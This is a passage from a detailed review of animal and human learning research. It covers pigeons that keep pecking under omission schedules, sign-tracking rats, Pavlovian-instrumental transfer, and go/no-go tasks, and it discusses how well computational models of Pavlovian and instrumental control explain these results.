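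If pecking a key cancels the grain, a pigeon that pecks it gets less grain, so the key comes before food less often and might attract fewer pecks for that reason alone. *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, by Schwartz and Williams, controlled for this by yoking. Pecking a red key cancelled the grain, while pecking a white key had no effect, and the white key led to grain as often as the same bird had obtained it on red-key trials. The eight pigeons still pecked the white key more. Since the two keys predicted food equally often, the cancellation rule itself must have reduced pecking on the red key. The instrumental controller evidently learned the rule, but did not stop the pecking entirely.

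In their other paper, Schwartz and Williams reported that almost all pecks under an omission rule lasted less than 20 milliseconds. They traced these short pecks to the pigeon's normal way of feeding. If they are right, an omission rule removes the pecks that depend on their consequences and leaves the short ones, which would explain why the same birds seem sensitive to the rule yet unable to follow it.

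Herrnstein and Loveland (1972) also got pigeons to peck when pecking lost them food. In *Food-avoidance in hungry pigeons, and other perplexities*, they put 23 pigeons through procedures in which a peck could bring food, delay it, prevent it, change the lights or do nothing. They concluded that pigeons did not appear to need food, or a stimulus associated with food, as a reward to start pecking or to keep pecking.

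In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), Schwartz lit a key before either food or electric shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was due. With strong shock the pigeons did not peck at all, and with weak shock they pecked on about half of the trials. When food trials and shock trials had different colours, the pigeons pecked on food trials, which lost them the grain, and did not peck on shock trials, where a peck would have prevented the shock. An animal that had simply learned what pecking does would have done the opposite. The result fits an account in which predicting food favours pecking and predicting pain does not. It also makes it hard to argue that the pigeons pecked because cancelling an outcome was itself rewarding.

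### The light going out as a hidden reward

All these explanations assume that the bird gains nothing by pecking. In the original procedure, however, a peck immediately turned off the key light. On trials without a peck, the light went off just as grain arrived. Animals can come to value a stimulus that regularly accompanies food, so a pigeon might come to value the light going out. Each peck would then bring a small reward, and persistent pecking would be ordinary instrumental behaviour.

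If this idea is right, each peck that turns off the light without food should weaken the association, so pecking should fade. As it fades, the bird should eat more often, the association should recover, and pecking should return. Schwartz pointed out that pecking in the experiments of Williams and Williams did rise and fall in this way. The 2006 model predicts similar feedback for a different reason, so the pattern does not favour either explanation.

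Schwartz tested this idea in 1972 with the four birds already mentioned. He kept the key lit until the feeder closed, so the light went out when the food ended, which the pigeons should have disliked, if anything. Two of the birds could still turn off the light by pecking, and they pecked on about half the trials. For the other two, the light stayed on for its full six seconds whatever they did, and they pecked on about two-thirds of the trials. The birds that could not turn off the light therefore pecked at least as much as those that could. With two birds in each group the difference means little, and Schwartz attributed it to normal variation. But all four birds lost a great deal of grain by pecking, and a reward from turning off the light cannot explain that.

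Hursh, Navarick and Fantino (1974), in *"Automaintenance"*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used the original arrangement, in which a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food, and 7 of their 12 pigeons never developed pecking. They moved four of the other five to a procedure in which a peck could not turn off the light immediately, and three of those stopped pecking. For the fifth bird, they separated the time when the light went off from the time when food arrived, and it stopped too. They argued that the light going out had been the reward, and that an omission procedure does not reliably produce pecking.

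The two results conflict less directly than they seem to. Schwartz left the key lit while the birds ate, and he suggested that this overlap strengthened the pairing of key and grain. His birds may therefore have felt a stronger Pavlovian pull than a bird whose light went out before it started to eat. Hursh and colleagues may also have weakened the pairing for their fifth bird when they separated light offset from food. The three birds that stopped are harder to explain this way, and turning off the light probably did contribute to their pecking.

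In a later experiment, reported in *Automaintenance without stimulus-change reinforcement*, Myerson and colleagues (1979) trained pigeons in pairs. Each peck by the leader postponed both the end of the light and the arrival of grain, for itself and for its partner, the follower. A leader that wanted the light to go off would therefore have done better not to peck. All the birds still began to peck, and they kept pecking through two exchanges of roles. Myerson and colleagues concluded that the signal for grain triggers the peck.

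Their procedure rules out light offset as an immediate reward, but food still came some time after a peck, whereas an omission schedule cancels it. The delayed food could therefore have strengthened a leader's pecks a little. This was probably not the main cause, because pecking was most frequent soon after the light came on and least frequent just before the food, whereas an accidental reward should concentrate pecking close to the food. Followers, whose pecks had no effect on the food, eventually showed the same pattern, although they developed it more slowly.

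### Pigeons that stop

Some models with an inferred Pavlovian weight predict that pecking will eventually stop, and several experiments found that it does, or very nearly.

One study compared eight pigeons with four crows. Six of the pigeons almost stopped pecking once pecks cancelled the food. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, concludes from the study that negative automaintenance, in which animals keep responding to a signal even though this cancels the food, is not guaranteed.

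The strongest challenge came from Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*. They gave 12 pigeons 17 to 27 sessions on an omission schedule. Beforehand, some of the birds had 14 to 16 sessions of ordinary autoshaping, some had 168 to 237, and some had 4 to 10 sessions in which pecking earned food. The omission rule virtually eliminated pecking in every condition, reducing it to an average of 1.3 responses per minute. A curve fitted to the decline gave final rates close to those of untrained birds.

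Pecks per minute are hard to compare with the percentages in older work. Lesaint and colleagues point out that a peck ended the trial in the original procedure, while in Sanabria and colleagues' procedure the key stayed lit for a fixed time and a bird could peck it repeatedly. If the rate counts only the time when the key was lit, and a trial lasts six seconds, as it did for Schwartz, then 1.3 pecks per minute is 1.3 pecks per ten trials. A bird would have pecked on at most 13% of trials, far fewer than any of Schwartz's birds.

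The next table lists the pigeon experiments in which a peck cancelled the food and for which we know how a peck affected the light.

| Experiment | Birds | Effect of a peck on the light | Pecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Williams | 13 | Turned it off | Most birds persisted |
| Schwartz, first pair | 2 | Turned it off | 47% and 50% of trials |
| Schwartz, second pair | 2 | None | 65% and 66% of trials |
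| Hursh and colleagues | 12 | Turned it off | 7 birds never started |
| Sanabria and colleagues | 12 | None | 1.3 responses per minute |

Light offset may have contributed to pecking in some birds, but it does not explain why the experiments disagree. Birds that could turn off the light kept pecking in one laboratory, while in another most did not start. Results also differed when birds could not turn it off, with pecks on two-thirds of trials in one experiment and hardly any in another.

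The decline that Sanabria and colleagues found is also consistent with a fixed weight. In the 2006 model, a bird with a weight of 0.2 pecks on 73% of trials when food is free and on fewer than 5% under an omission rule, so its pecking will start high and then nearly stop with no change in the weight. The experiment is evidence against the weight being high in all pigeons. Pecking on at most 13% of trials implies a weight of no more than about 0.33 at μ = 5, compared with 0.64 or more for Schwartz's birds.

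The long pre-training is more informative about habit. If repetition alone could entrench pecking, more than 168 sessions in which pecking did no harm should have done so. Those sessions should also have taught the birds that food does not depend on what they do, which would raise the Pavlovian weight in Dorfman and Gershman's model. The pigeons with this history still ended up hardly pecking at all. They may have taken longer to reach that point, as a model with an inferred weight predicts, but such a model does not predict that the history would keep them pecking indefinitely.

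### Approach without contact

An automatic counter on a key or lever records only contact. A 1987 study of the form of these responses found that approach to the key can continue after pecking stops. A pigeon may therefore stop losing food while the light still attracts it, and an experimenter who counts only pecks will wrongly conclude that the attraction has gone.

The best evidence comes from rats, which usually grab and bite a lever that signals food. Stiers and Silberberg (1974) compared rats under an omission rule, where touching the lever cancelled the food, with rats whose touches had no such effect. Rats under the omission rule touched the lever on fewer trials and made fewer contacts on those trials, and more of them stopped responding. Their remaining contacts also differed in form and duration. Stiers and Silberberg thought the results agreed well with those from pigeons. According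 to a short summary on Behaviorist Book Club, which is less reliable than the original abstract, an omission rule almost ended lever pressing in guinea pigs.

Later experimenters tested whether the change in form came from the omission rule or just from getting less food. They paired each rat on the omission schedule with a yoked rat that got the same food regardless of what it did. The yoked rats did not change how they touched the lever. The rats on the omission schedule made subtle adjustments to the movements that lost them food, rather than simply dropping them.

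*Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation* (Townsend, Amaya and colleagues, 2023) reports two omission experiments, each with 18 rats. The rats first had 12 training sessions. In each session, one lever entered the cage 25 times for ten seconds, followed by a food pellet, and another lever appeared 25 times with no pellet. In the next seven sessions, any press that moved the food lever cancelled the pellet. The researchers filmed the rats' whole response and scored the videos second by second, separating bites and grabs from light touches, sniffs and stares.

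The rats quickly pressed less and earned more pellets, but they kept orienting towards the lever and sniffing it, which did not move it and so lost them no pellets. Townsend and colleagues had also injected some of the rats with drugs that block receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, in a part of the brain involved in motivation. Blocking nicotinic receptors made the original vigorous response last longer, while blocking muscarinic receptors sped up the change to gentler behaviour.

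In *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, Townsend and Smith compared lever counts with detailed scoring of rats' behaviour from the last session of ordinary training through five omission sessions. They argue that the drop in lever presses under omission hides how the rats still respond to the cue, because much of that behaviour never moves the lever.

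The rat experiments are good evidence that a cue stays attractive after the animal has learned that touching it loses food, but rather weak evidence that the animal keeps losing the food, since most of the rats found a way to stay near the lever and still eat. The pigeon experiments tend not to separate these two claims. The rat results also suggest that the Pavlovian controller triggers a general behavior such as approach, and that experience can shape the details.

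Food may be rewarding the sniffing, though, so its persistence is not clean evidence of Pavlovian control. The omission rule cancels food only after a press, and a rat that sniffs the lever without moving it still gets a pellet a few seconds later. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to cancel the food whenever the rat came near the lever, even without pressing it. If the rat still came near, ordinary reward could not explain the approach.

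### Sign-trackers, goal-trackers and the pigeons that disagree

When a lever signals food, some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, go to where the food will arrive. The two types also differ in their dopamine signals. Lesaint and colleagues, who had built a model of these rats, propose that pigeons differ in the same way. On this account, the pigeons studied by Williams and Williams would have been mostly sign-trackers, and those studied by Sanabria and colleagues mostly goal-trackers.

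Their model combines the object values described in the previous section with a planning system. This system learns what each action leads to, so it predicts that pecking the key ends the trial without food. The stored object values don't reflect this and favour approaching and pecking the lit key. The weight on the stored values plays much the same role as ω in the 2006 model.

When the key lights up, the simulated pigeon can go to the key, go to the food tray or wander about. At the key, it can peck and lose the food, or hold back and get it. Nothing it does at the tray loses the food. A bird whose planning system dominates will therefore go to the tray. A bird in which stored values dominate tends to end up at the key, where it often pecks.

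Lesaint and colleagues simulated eight birds of each type. With a weight of 0.9 on the stored values, the birds lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session and never learned to do better. With a weight of 0.2, they mostly refrained from approaching the food signal. Only this weight and one other setting differed between the simulations of the two laboratories' birds. With different settings from the other birds', the model could also reproduce the behavior of the one bird in Williams and Williams's experiment that collected over 90% of its food.

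The model gives a reasonable account of how one mechanism could produce both results, but the match is qualitative. Lesaint and colleagues set the parameters by hand because the published data were not detailed enough for automatic fitting. They also simulated the same task for both laboratories, although the real procedures differed in whether a peck ended the trial. Only differences between the simulated birds could therefore produce the different results. Lesaint and colleagues accept that the procedures may matter too and offer individual differences as only part of the explanation.

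More seriously, nobody had sorted these pigeons into types beforehand. In the model, a bird is labeled a sign-tracker because it kept pecking, and the label is then used to explain the pecking. Chance alone is unlikely to have filled one laboratory with goal-trackers. If half of all pigeons were goal-trackers, the probability of drawing 12 in a row would be 1 in 4,096. The laboratories' birds would need to have differed because of their stock or earlier training. That is quite possible, as Townsend and colleagues report that nearly all rats from their supplier become sign-trackers.

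It is also unclear whether sign-tracking is a trait of the individual animal. In one experiment, the same rats approached a lever that signalled food but went to the food tray when a tone signalled it, so the response depended on the cue as well as the rat. Their attraction to the lever reduced the food they earned in a choice task and lasted longer under an omission rule than their response to the tone did. A localised light that a pigeon can peck may attract it more strongly than a cue with no definite location, and small differences in the light, such as whether it stays on while the bird eats, could shift a whole group from one pattern to the other.

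Researchers could test the proposal of Lesaint and colleagues directly by classifying pigeons during free-food training according to whether they go to the key or the tray. If the proposal is right, the birds that go to the key should be the ones that keep losing grain when the omission rule begins. Townsend and colleagues ran a similar test with rats, starting with animals that almost all approached the lever. Those rats cut back their pressing within a few sessions, whereas the simulated sign-tracking pigeons never did. Either pigeons approach cues less flexibly than rats do, or a strong attraction to the cue is not enough to make an animal keep losing food.

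## Pavlovian-instrumental transfer: how reward cues alter separately learned actions

Dayan and colleagues' 2006 model leaves out Pavlovian-instrumental transfer (PIT), in which a cue changes how an animal performs an action that it learned separately. For example, a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press faster while it hears a tone that used to come before food.

### The three-stage design

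*Motivational control of habits*, a brain-imaging study, describes the usual design. In the cue training stage, a high tone comes with food pellets and a low tone with sugar solution, and the animal has no lever to press. In the action training stage, no tones play, and pressing the left lever earns pellets while pressing the right lever earns sugar solution. In the test, the levers are available and the tones play from time to time, but no food arrives. Researchers compare pressing during each tone with pressing during silence. Some laboratories train the action before the cue.

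In the transfer design, the tone and the lever never occur together before the test. If the tone played while a rat was earning food with the lever, the food could strengthen pressing in response to the tone, and the rat would learn to press whenever it heard it. No food comes during the test, so the rat can't learn this link then either. A change in pressing must therefore come from what the rat already knew about the tone and the food, or from the sound itself. Marshall, Halbout and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible control of Pavlovian-instrumental transfer based on expected reward value*, report that in several of their earlier experiments, sounds that did not predict food typically had little or no effect on pressing.

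Even with this design, the tone could indirectly lead the rat to favour the left lever if the tone makes it think of pellets and pellets remind it of that lever.

### General and specific transfer

Campese and Laurent (2023) distinguish two effects in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*. In general transfer, a cue for one reward makes an animal work harder at actions that earn other rewards. In specific transfer, a cue for a particular reward steers the animal towards the action that earned the same reward and away from other actions.

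*Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions* (Corbit and Balleine, 2005) measured both effects in the same rats. The foods were pellets, a sugar solution and a salted carbohydrate solution. Each rat learned to press two levers, each for a different food, until one press in ten produced food on average. The rats then had ten sessions in which three sounds each predicted one of the three foods. Each sound lasted two minutes and played four times per session, and food arrived about every 30 seconds while it was on. One sound predicted the food that the rat had not earned with either lever, so it could not remind the rat of a particular lever.

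The rats had one lever at a time during the test, which began with eight minutes of silence. Twelve rats that had undergone sham surgery, which leaves the brain intact, pressed about 2.5 times a minute in silence. They pressed more when the sound predicted the food that lever earned than when it predicted the other lever's food. The sound for the third food increased pressing on both levers.

The sound for the third food raised pressing, but the sound for the other lever's food did not have this effect, so not every food cue simply adds energy. Corbit and Balleine suggest that the memory of a food retrieves the action that earns it, and that this inhibits other actions. They acknowledge that this inhibition is not well understood.

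Specific transfer can be large in people. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and cue-guided behavior in humans*, participants chose between two responses while they saw a task-irrelevant cue. On average, they made 8.28 responses that matched the cue's reward and 2.25 that did not. *Triggering Avoidance* found that, in a task with unpleasant outcomes, specific transfer changed which response people chose but not how forcefully they made it, while general transfer did the reverse.

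### Lesions that remove one effect and spare the other

Corbit and Balleine also tested ten rats with lesions of the basolateral amygdala and ten with lesions of the neighbouring central nucleus. Both regions are part of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn about rewards and threats.

The rats with basolateral lesions lost specific transfer, pressing at similar rates whether or not the sound matched the lever, but the sound for the third food still raised their pressing. The rats with central lesions still favoured the matching lever but showed no clear general transfer. (The paper reports that they differed significantly from intact rats on the general test, but prints the probability as below 0.38, presumably a misprint for 0.038.) All three groups learned the levers and the sounds about equally well, so a general failure to learn would not explain the results.

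This helped resolve a disagreement in earlier work. Some laboratories had found that basolateral lesions abolished transfer, and others had found that only central lesions did. The first laboratories had used two levers and two foods, which measures specific transfer, while the others had used one lever and one cue, which mostly measures general transfer. The nucleus accumbens, which receives signals from the amygdala, divides in a similar way. According to the review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, general transfer depends on its core and specific transfer on its shell.

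The division may not hold for cues that predict harm. In *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022) found that both kinds of transfer depended on the central nucleus in rats that had learned to avoid shock. Corbit and Balleine made their lesions before any training, so their results don't show whether a region is needed to learn about the cue or to use that knowledge later.

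Besides connecting cues to actions, the basolateral amygdala appears to help rats adjust their actions when a food becomes less valuable to them. In another experiment, Corbit and Balleine let rats eat one of two foods freely for an hour and then offered both levers. Intact rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten, but rats with basolateral lesions pressed both levers about equally. The lesioned rats could still tell the foods apart, because when given food directly they ate less of the one they had just had.

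In the 2006 model of Dayan and colleagues, the state value *v* is a single number. This might be enough to produce general transfer, which does not depend on which food the cue predicts. It can't produce specific transfer, because a sound that predicts pellets and a sound that predicts equally valuable sugar solution have the same *v* but favour different levers. Specific transfer therefore requires information about the identity of the reward.

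### Energy or approach?

A rat that presses a lever is both active and approaching something, so the rat experiments can't show whether a reward cue energises behaviour in general or favours approach in particular. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011) separated these possibilities in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, in which 46 healthy adults sorted pictures of mushrooms for money.

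In one block of trials, participants could collect a mushroom by moving the cursor onto it and clicking, or leave it by doing nothing for 1.5 seconds. In the other block they could throw a mushroom away or keep it by doing nothing. For 24 participants, throwing away meant moving the cursor away from the mushroom and clicking in an empty frame. The other 22 began each trial with the mouse button held down and threw the mushroom away by letting go.

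Participants had to learn by trial and error which mushrooms were good. They won 20 cents for a correct choice and lost 20 cents for a wrong one, either every time or 70% of the time. Acting was correct for half of the mushrooms and doing nothing for the other half, so collecting and throwing away were equally profitable when correct.

Participants then watched five abstract pictures, each with its own tone and followed by its own outcome: a gain of €1, a gain of 10 cents, nothing, a loss of 10 cents or a loss of €1. In the test, the mushrooms appeared against a background tiled with one of these pictures, so moving towards a mushroom did not mean moving towards the picture. Participants got no feedback but knew that their choices still counted towards their pay.

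The possible explanations of transfer make different predictions about a background that predicts a gain:

| What a reward cue does | Collecting a mushroom | Throwing a mushroom away |
|---|---|---|
| Energises any action | More | More |
| Strengthens whichever response earns money | No overall change | No overall change |
| Favours approach over withdrawal | More | Less |

The results matched the last row. Backgrounds that predicted a gain made participants collect more and throw away less, and backgrounds that predicted a loss did the opposite. The effect on collecting appeared in 45 of the 46 participants. The effect on throwing away appeared in 30, and did not differ reliably between people who moved the cursor away and people who released the button.

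To check that differences in learning had not produced this pattern, Huys and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model to every choice. Leaving out a noise term, its rule for the test was

probability of acting = σ(*Q*(act) − *Q*(do nothing) + *b* + *f*)

Here *b* is a fixed bias for or against acting, with one value for collecting and another for throwing away. The effect of the background is *f*. The 2006 model assumes that the Pavlovian effect is proportional to value and always favours one chosen action. Huys and colleagues instead estimated *f* separately for each of the five backgrounds in each block, giving ten numbers, and assumed nothing about their order or sign. As the background's value increased, the estimates still rose for collecting and fell for throwing away.

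In the model, people also learned to collect and to throw away equally well. Allowing separate learning rates for the two blocks worsened the model's score from 4,606 to 4,626, on a measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. But participants had a fixed bias against throwing away, whatever the background. Huys and colleagues suggest that this bias could itself be Pavlovian, because the task was profitable overall and a rewarding situation should discourage withdrawal.

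General activation did have some effect on response speed. Participants responded faster when the background predicted a large gain or a large loss than when it predicted nothing. Huys and colleagues had not expected this effect, which was significant only when the blocks were combined (p = 0.03).

The experiment is good evidence that a reward cue can suppress a profitable active response, which an account based only on energy cannot explain. But it doesn't show what makes a response an approach or a withdrawal, because participants might have reacted to the movement or to the labels "collect" and "throw away". Huys and colleagues also did not test a version in which the best a participant could do was avoid losing money, and they expect this might change the Pavlovian effects.

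### When transfer costs the animal something

In the usual test, pressing the lever delivers no reward, so a cue that changes how often a rat presses can at most make it waste a little effort. Transfer therefore shows that a cue can influence an action, but not that the influence works against the animal's interests. Testing that requires a design in which following the cue leaves the animal worse off.

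The mushroom task is one such design because participants' choices affected their earnings. A wrong choice cost them 40 cents compared with the right one when feedback was always accurate, and 16 cents on average when feedback was 70% accurate. A background that predicts a gain encourages collecting, which helps when the mushroom is good and hurts when it is bad.

Under the softmax rule, the two effects don't quite cancel. Suppose a participant with no background would choose correctly on 73% of trials, which corresponds to a difference in preference of 1, and the background adds 1 to the preference for collecting. The participant now collects 88% of the good mushrooms but leaves only 50% of the bad ones, for an average of 69%. The loss is always larger than the gain because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. Here the participant makes about 4 fewer correct choices in every 100, which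 reduces earnings by about 1.6 cents per trial at 40 cents an error. This conflict is small compared with that of Schwartz's pigeons, which lost about half their grain or more by pecking.

A reward cue can also make an animal work less. Marshall and colleagues trained 26 rats to press a lever for pellets, then paired two 30-second sounds with free pellets that arrived when the sound ended. The two sounds predicted one and three pellets in one group, three and three in another, and three and nine in the third. In the test, the sound for one pellet increased lever pressing, while the sounds for three and nine pellets reduced it, especially towards the end of the sound, when food was due. In both groups whose sounds predicted different amounts, rats pressed less during the sound for more pellets. Rats also tended to check the food port more when they expected more food, although not reliably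 more for nine pellets than for three.

This is hard to explain with theories that tie a cue's motivating power directly to its state value, including an earlier theory by Dayan and Balleine. If a higher *v* energized every action, the nine-pellet sound should have increased pressing the most. Marshall and colleagues argue that cues do motivate, but that the animal can suppress this motivation when seeking new food would interfere with collecting food that is about to arrive. An animal in the wrong place when the food arrives loses more if that food is more valuable.

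The result fits the 2006 model better than it fits those theories, because the model gives its bonus only to approach. If approach here means going to the food port, a larger expected reward should draw the rat to the port and away from the lever. Marshall and colleagues doubt that the two responses simply competed for time, because pressing and port checking were not generally negatively correlated across time periods within individual rats. But each correlation used at most 12 periods, so only one stronger than about −0.58 would have been significant. Their finer analysis is more persuasive, because in it pressing and port checking interfered with each other for only about a second, and rats often pressed the lever and then checked the port.

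In a second experiment, 16 rats learned that one sound predicted three banana pellets and another predicted three chocolate pellets. The researchers then made one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with injections that cause nausea. Afterwards, the sound for that flavour suppressed pressing less than the other sound did, and drew the rats to the port less often. The rats had not heard either sound since the injections, so a fixed reflex tied to the sound would not have changed. The change must have come from how the rats now valued the food.

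Stopping to wait for food may not be a mistake. The rats had learned to press the lever on a schedule that made a new pellet available after an average of 45 seconds and kept it available until the next press. If that schedule had still been running, pausing for the length of a sound would have delayed a pellet by at most 30 seconds, and nine free pellets are easily worth that delay. The omission schedule remains the stronger evidence of conflict, because responding to the cue cancels the food that the cue predicts.

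### Working for food that has lost its value

Specific transfer may have a different disadvantage, which is that a cue for a food could still steer an animal towards the action that earned the food after the animal has stopped wanting it. Researchers have tested this by reducing the food's value between training and test.

The effect of devaluing a food on transfer depends on the method. After taste aversion training, which pairs the food with nausea, rats reject the food but still show specific transfer. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found this together, and Rescorla and Peter Holland each found it separately. Holland also found that general transfer persisted. When researchers instead feed rats until they are no longer hungry, general transfer disappears and specific transfer remains.

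A third method gives the rat unlimited access to just one of the foods. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, Panayi and Killcross (2022) let rats drink one of two flavoured solutions for an hour before testing them. In the first experiment, 16 rats had both levers. During the sound for the solution they had not drunk, they favoured the matching lever as usual, but during the sound for the solution they had just drunk, they favoured the lever for the other one. The rats might have been avoiding the lever for the drink they were tired of, so the second experiment tested 14 rats with one lever at a time. Specific transfer was still absent for the drink they had just had, and present for the other.

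| How researchers reduced the food's value | General transfer | Specific transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing the food with nausea | Survived | Survived |
| Feeding the animal until full | Abolished | Survived |
| Unlimited access to one food | Not clearly measured | Abolished by Panayi and Killcross, reported intact by two other groups |

Panayi and Killcross do not think loss of value explains their result, since nausea also removes the food's value but leaves specific transfer intact. They propose that an hour of drinking makes the rat temporarily less responsive to the flavour, an effect called habituation. The sound would then fail to bring the flavour to mind, and so would not bring the matching lever to mind either. They also question the two studies that disagree with them. Both offered two levers at once, and in both the rats were already pressing the lever for the sated food less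 before any sound played. In one, the matching sound reduced pressing on the other lever but did not increase pressing on the matching lever. The habituation proposal is plausible, but Panayi and Killcross did not measure habituation separately from loss of value.

Their experiments also produced no general transfer. The sound for the third food, pellets, did not reliably raise pressing on any lever. An hour of drinking a sweet solution had probably made the rats less hungry, and the studies that fed rats until they were full suggest that reduced hunger alone would abolish general transfer.

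General transfer therefore behaves roughly as a Pavlovian controller with a state value should, at least for hunger, because the cue loses its effect when food in general is worth less. It is harder to explain why general transfer survives nausea, unless the animal has to meet the cue again before the cue's value changes. In specific transfer, a cue that predicts a particular food makes a rat press more for that food even when the rat would refuse to eat it. This doesn't require the cue to have any value at the time, so it is a poor example of one value producing two conflicting actions. It looks more like an association that prompts an action regardless of whether the result is worth having.

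According to the review *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals*, longer training of an action increases transfer, which suggests that habits are more susceptible to cues than planned actions are. *Triggering Avoidance* reports that extra practice strengthened specific transfer in people but had no effect on general transfer. This agrees with Dayan and colleagues' expectation that Pavlovian influences have less effect on a controller that plans ahead.

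### Do people just believe the cue?

A simpler explanation in people is that they follow the cue because they think it is informative. Someone who sees a picture associated with chocolate, with two keys to choose from and no feedback, might reasonably conclude that chocolate is available and press the key that used to earn it. They would be acting on an inference rather than a reflex, even though the cue is uninformative.

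The same reasoning could explain the results of Huys and colleagues. A participant who sees a mushroom on a background that used to bring €1 might guess that the mushroom is good and should be collected rather than thrown away. The Pavlovian explanation also predicts more collecting and less throwing away. Huys and colleagues told participants to continue the mushroom task as before, but they did not say whether the backgrounds mattered or measure what participants believed.

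They accept that participants may have deliberately considered the backgrounds, and say this would show that Pavlovian influences affect deliberate choice. This seems to give the Pavlovian account too much credit. If a participant is mistaken about which mushrooms yield rewards, the instrumental controller is working normally with bad information, and a second controller isn't needed to explain the participant's choices.

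Some of the evidence is harder to explain by belief. In *Triggering Avoidance*, general transfer changed how hard people responded but not which response they chose, whereas a belief about which action will be rewarded should mainly affect choice. In the mushroom task, a belief that good backgrounds mean good mushrooms should have affected both blocks about equally, but the effect was much more consistent for collecting. This result is only weak evidence, though, because a bias against throwing things away might have hidden some of the effect.

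Belief might also be relevant to rats in a limited sense. Corbit and Balleine suggest that specific transfer may depend on the information a cue carries and not on its motivational effect. But rats that press for food they now find disgusting are not simply using information about which lever delivers it, because a rat choosing by consequences would have no reason to press for that food.

A more direct test in people would be to tell some participants that the cues do not indicate which action will be rewarded, ask everyone afterwards what they believed, and check whether transfer remains among those who understood. If it disappeared, most of the human evidence for specific transfer would no longer be evidence about Pavlovian control.

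### Addiction and relapse

Transfer interests researchers partly because it resembles what happens when a person who has given up a drug encounters something associated with it. *Effective Connectivity during an Avoidance-Based Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer Task* gives the example of a smoker who sees an ashtray and then seeks out a cigarette. It also describes a proposal that relapse can involve avoidance, with people taking the drug to escape the unpleasant effects of abstinence.

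Animal experiments give this idea some support. *Changes in Dopamine Transmission in the Nucleus Accumbens Shell and Core* describes work by Corbit and colleagues in which cues for alcohol increased pressing for both alcohol and sugar, while cues for sugar increased pressing only for sugar. Inactivating the core of the nucleus accumbens impaired the effect of the alcohol cues, and inactivating the shell impaired the effect of the sugar cues. Alcohol cues would be harder to escape if they could energise many kinds of behaviour, but these results do not show that they would make an animal seek alcohol over something else.

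Drugs may also weaken an animal's ability to hold back. In earlier work, Marshall and colleagues found that rats repeatedly exposed to cocaine were worse at adjusting their pressing to when food was due. The researchers gave the drug themselves, so the exposure came before the problem. Adolescent rats showed a similar problem, pressing more during a cue for highly probable food, when adults pressed less.

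The human evidence is mostly correlational. Maria Garbusow and colleagues reported in 2016 that transfer effects in the nucleus accumbens are related to relapse in alcohol dependence. This could be because cues cause relapse, or because people with more severe dependence both respond more strongly to cues and are more likely to relapse. Years of drinking could also have changed the brain response, making it a sign of past drinking rather than a cause of future drinking. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to reduce transfer in randomly chosen patients and test whether they relapsed less often than the others.

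Correlations with personality have similar problems and are often weaker. *Triggering Avoidance* reports a correlation of 0.34 (p = 0.04) between general transfer and a questionnaire measure of sensitivity to punishment, but the researchers tested several correlations and only this one was significant. With four independent tests, the chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck is about 19%. Huys and colleagues found no relationship between their model's parameters and any measure of anxiety or depression, but their participants were all healthy, which makes such a relationship harder to detect.

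## Human go/no-go tasks and the models fitted to them

In a transfer experiment, people learn about the cue and the action separately. Outside the laboratory, they more often have to learn at the same time whether a situation could bring a gain or a loss and whether to act in it. The crossed go/no-go task recreates this. It combines each response, pressing a button ("go") or withholding the press ("no-go"), with a possible gain and with a possible loss.

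In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) gave the task to 47 healthy adults. Each trial began with one of four abstract pictures, and then a circle appeared on the left or right of the screen. Participants could press the key for that side within one second or do nothing. Two pictures signalled a chance to win £1, and the other two signalled a risk of losing £1. In each pair, pressing was correct for one picture and doing nothing was correct for the other. A correct response brought the better outcome 80% of the time, and a wrong response 20%. Participants knew that outcomes were partly random and that either response could be correct, but they had to learn by trial and error which response was correct for each picture. Each picture appeared 60 times.

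A Pavlovian controller should favour pressing when a picture predicts money and withholding when it predicts a loss. This helps with two of the pictures but interferes when a person has to withhold to win or press to avoid a loss.

Withholding a press to win resembles the omission schedule, because the picture predicts money but pressing usually prevents the win. The tasks differ in two ways. A press still wins £1 on one trial in five, and participants press in response to the circle rather than the picture, whereas pigeons peck the light that predicts the grain. Pressing to avoid a loss resembles the trials on which Schwartz's pigeons could have prevented a shock by pecking but did not.

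### Accuracy, and what instruction changes

Participants improved on all four pictures, but they were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and better at withholding to avoid a loss than at withholding to win. Averaged over the two responses, they did about as well with gains as with losses, so they were not simply more motivated by money they could win. They also had no trouble with the keys, pressing the wrong side on fewer than 0.1% of trials.

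Guitart-Masip and colleagues plotted accuracy for each picture without listing percentages, but they reported that only 26 of 47 participants mastered the task, although it had just four pictures and two responses. Mastery required correct responses to every picture on at least 60% of its trials over the whole experiment and at least 80% in the second half.

A later review, *Action versus valence in decision making* (Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, 2014), reports that some participants did substantially worse than chance at withholding a response to win money. Two participants scanned in the 2012 study withheld so rarely in this condition that the researchers had to leave them out of part of the imaging analysis, yet both were right more than 80% of the time on each of the other three pictures. A general failure to learn or pay attention can't explain this pattern.

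People do much better when they are carefully told the rules and given plenty of practice, choosing correctly on more than 95% of trials whether they stand to gain or lose. But they still press more slowly when they might lose. Studies described in the 2014 review found that lowering serotonin, another of the brain's chemical messengers, removed this slowing. In the instructed version, the prospect of a gain had no matching effect on withholding. The slowing fits the idea that people who fully know the rule still feel some pull from the cue, but knowing the rule prevents nearly all errors. The pigeons of Schwartz and Williams, by contrast, were sensitive to the omission rule but kept losing grain.

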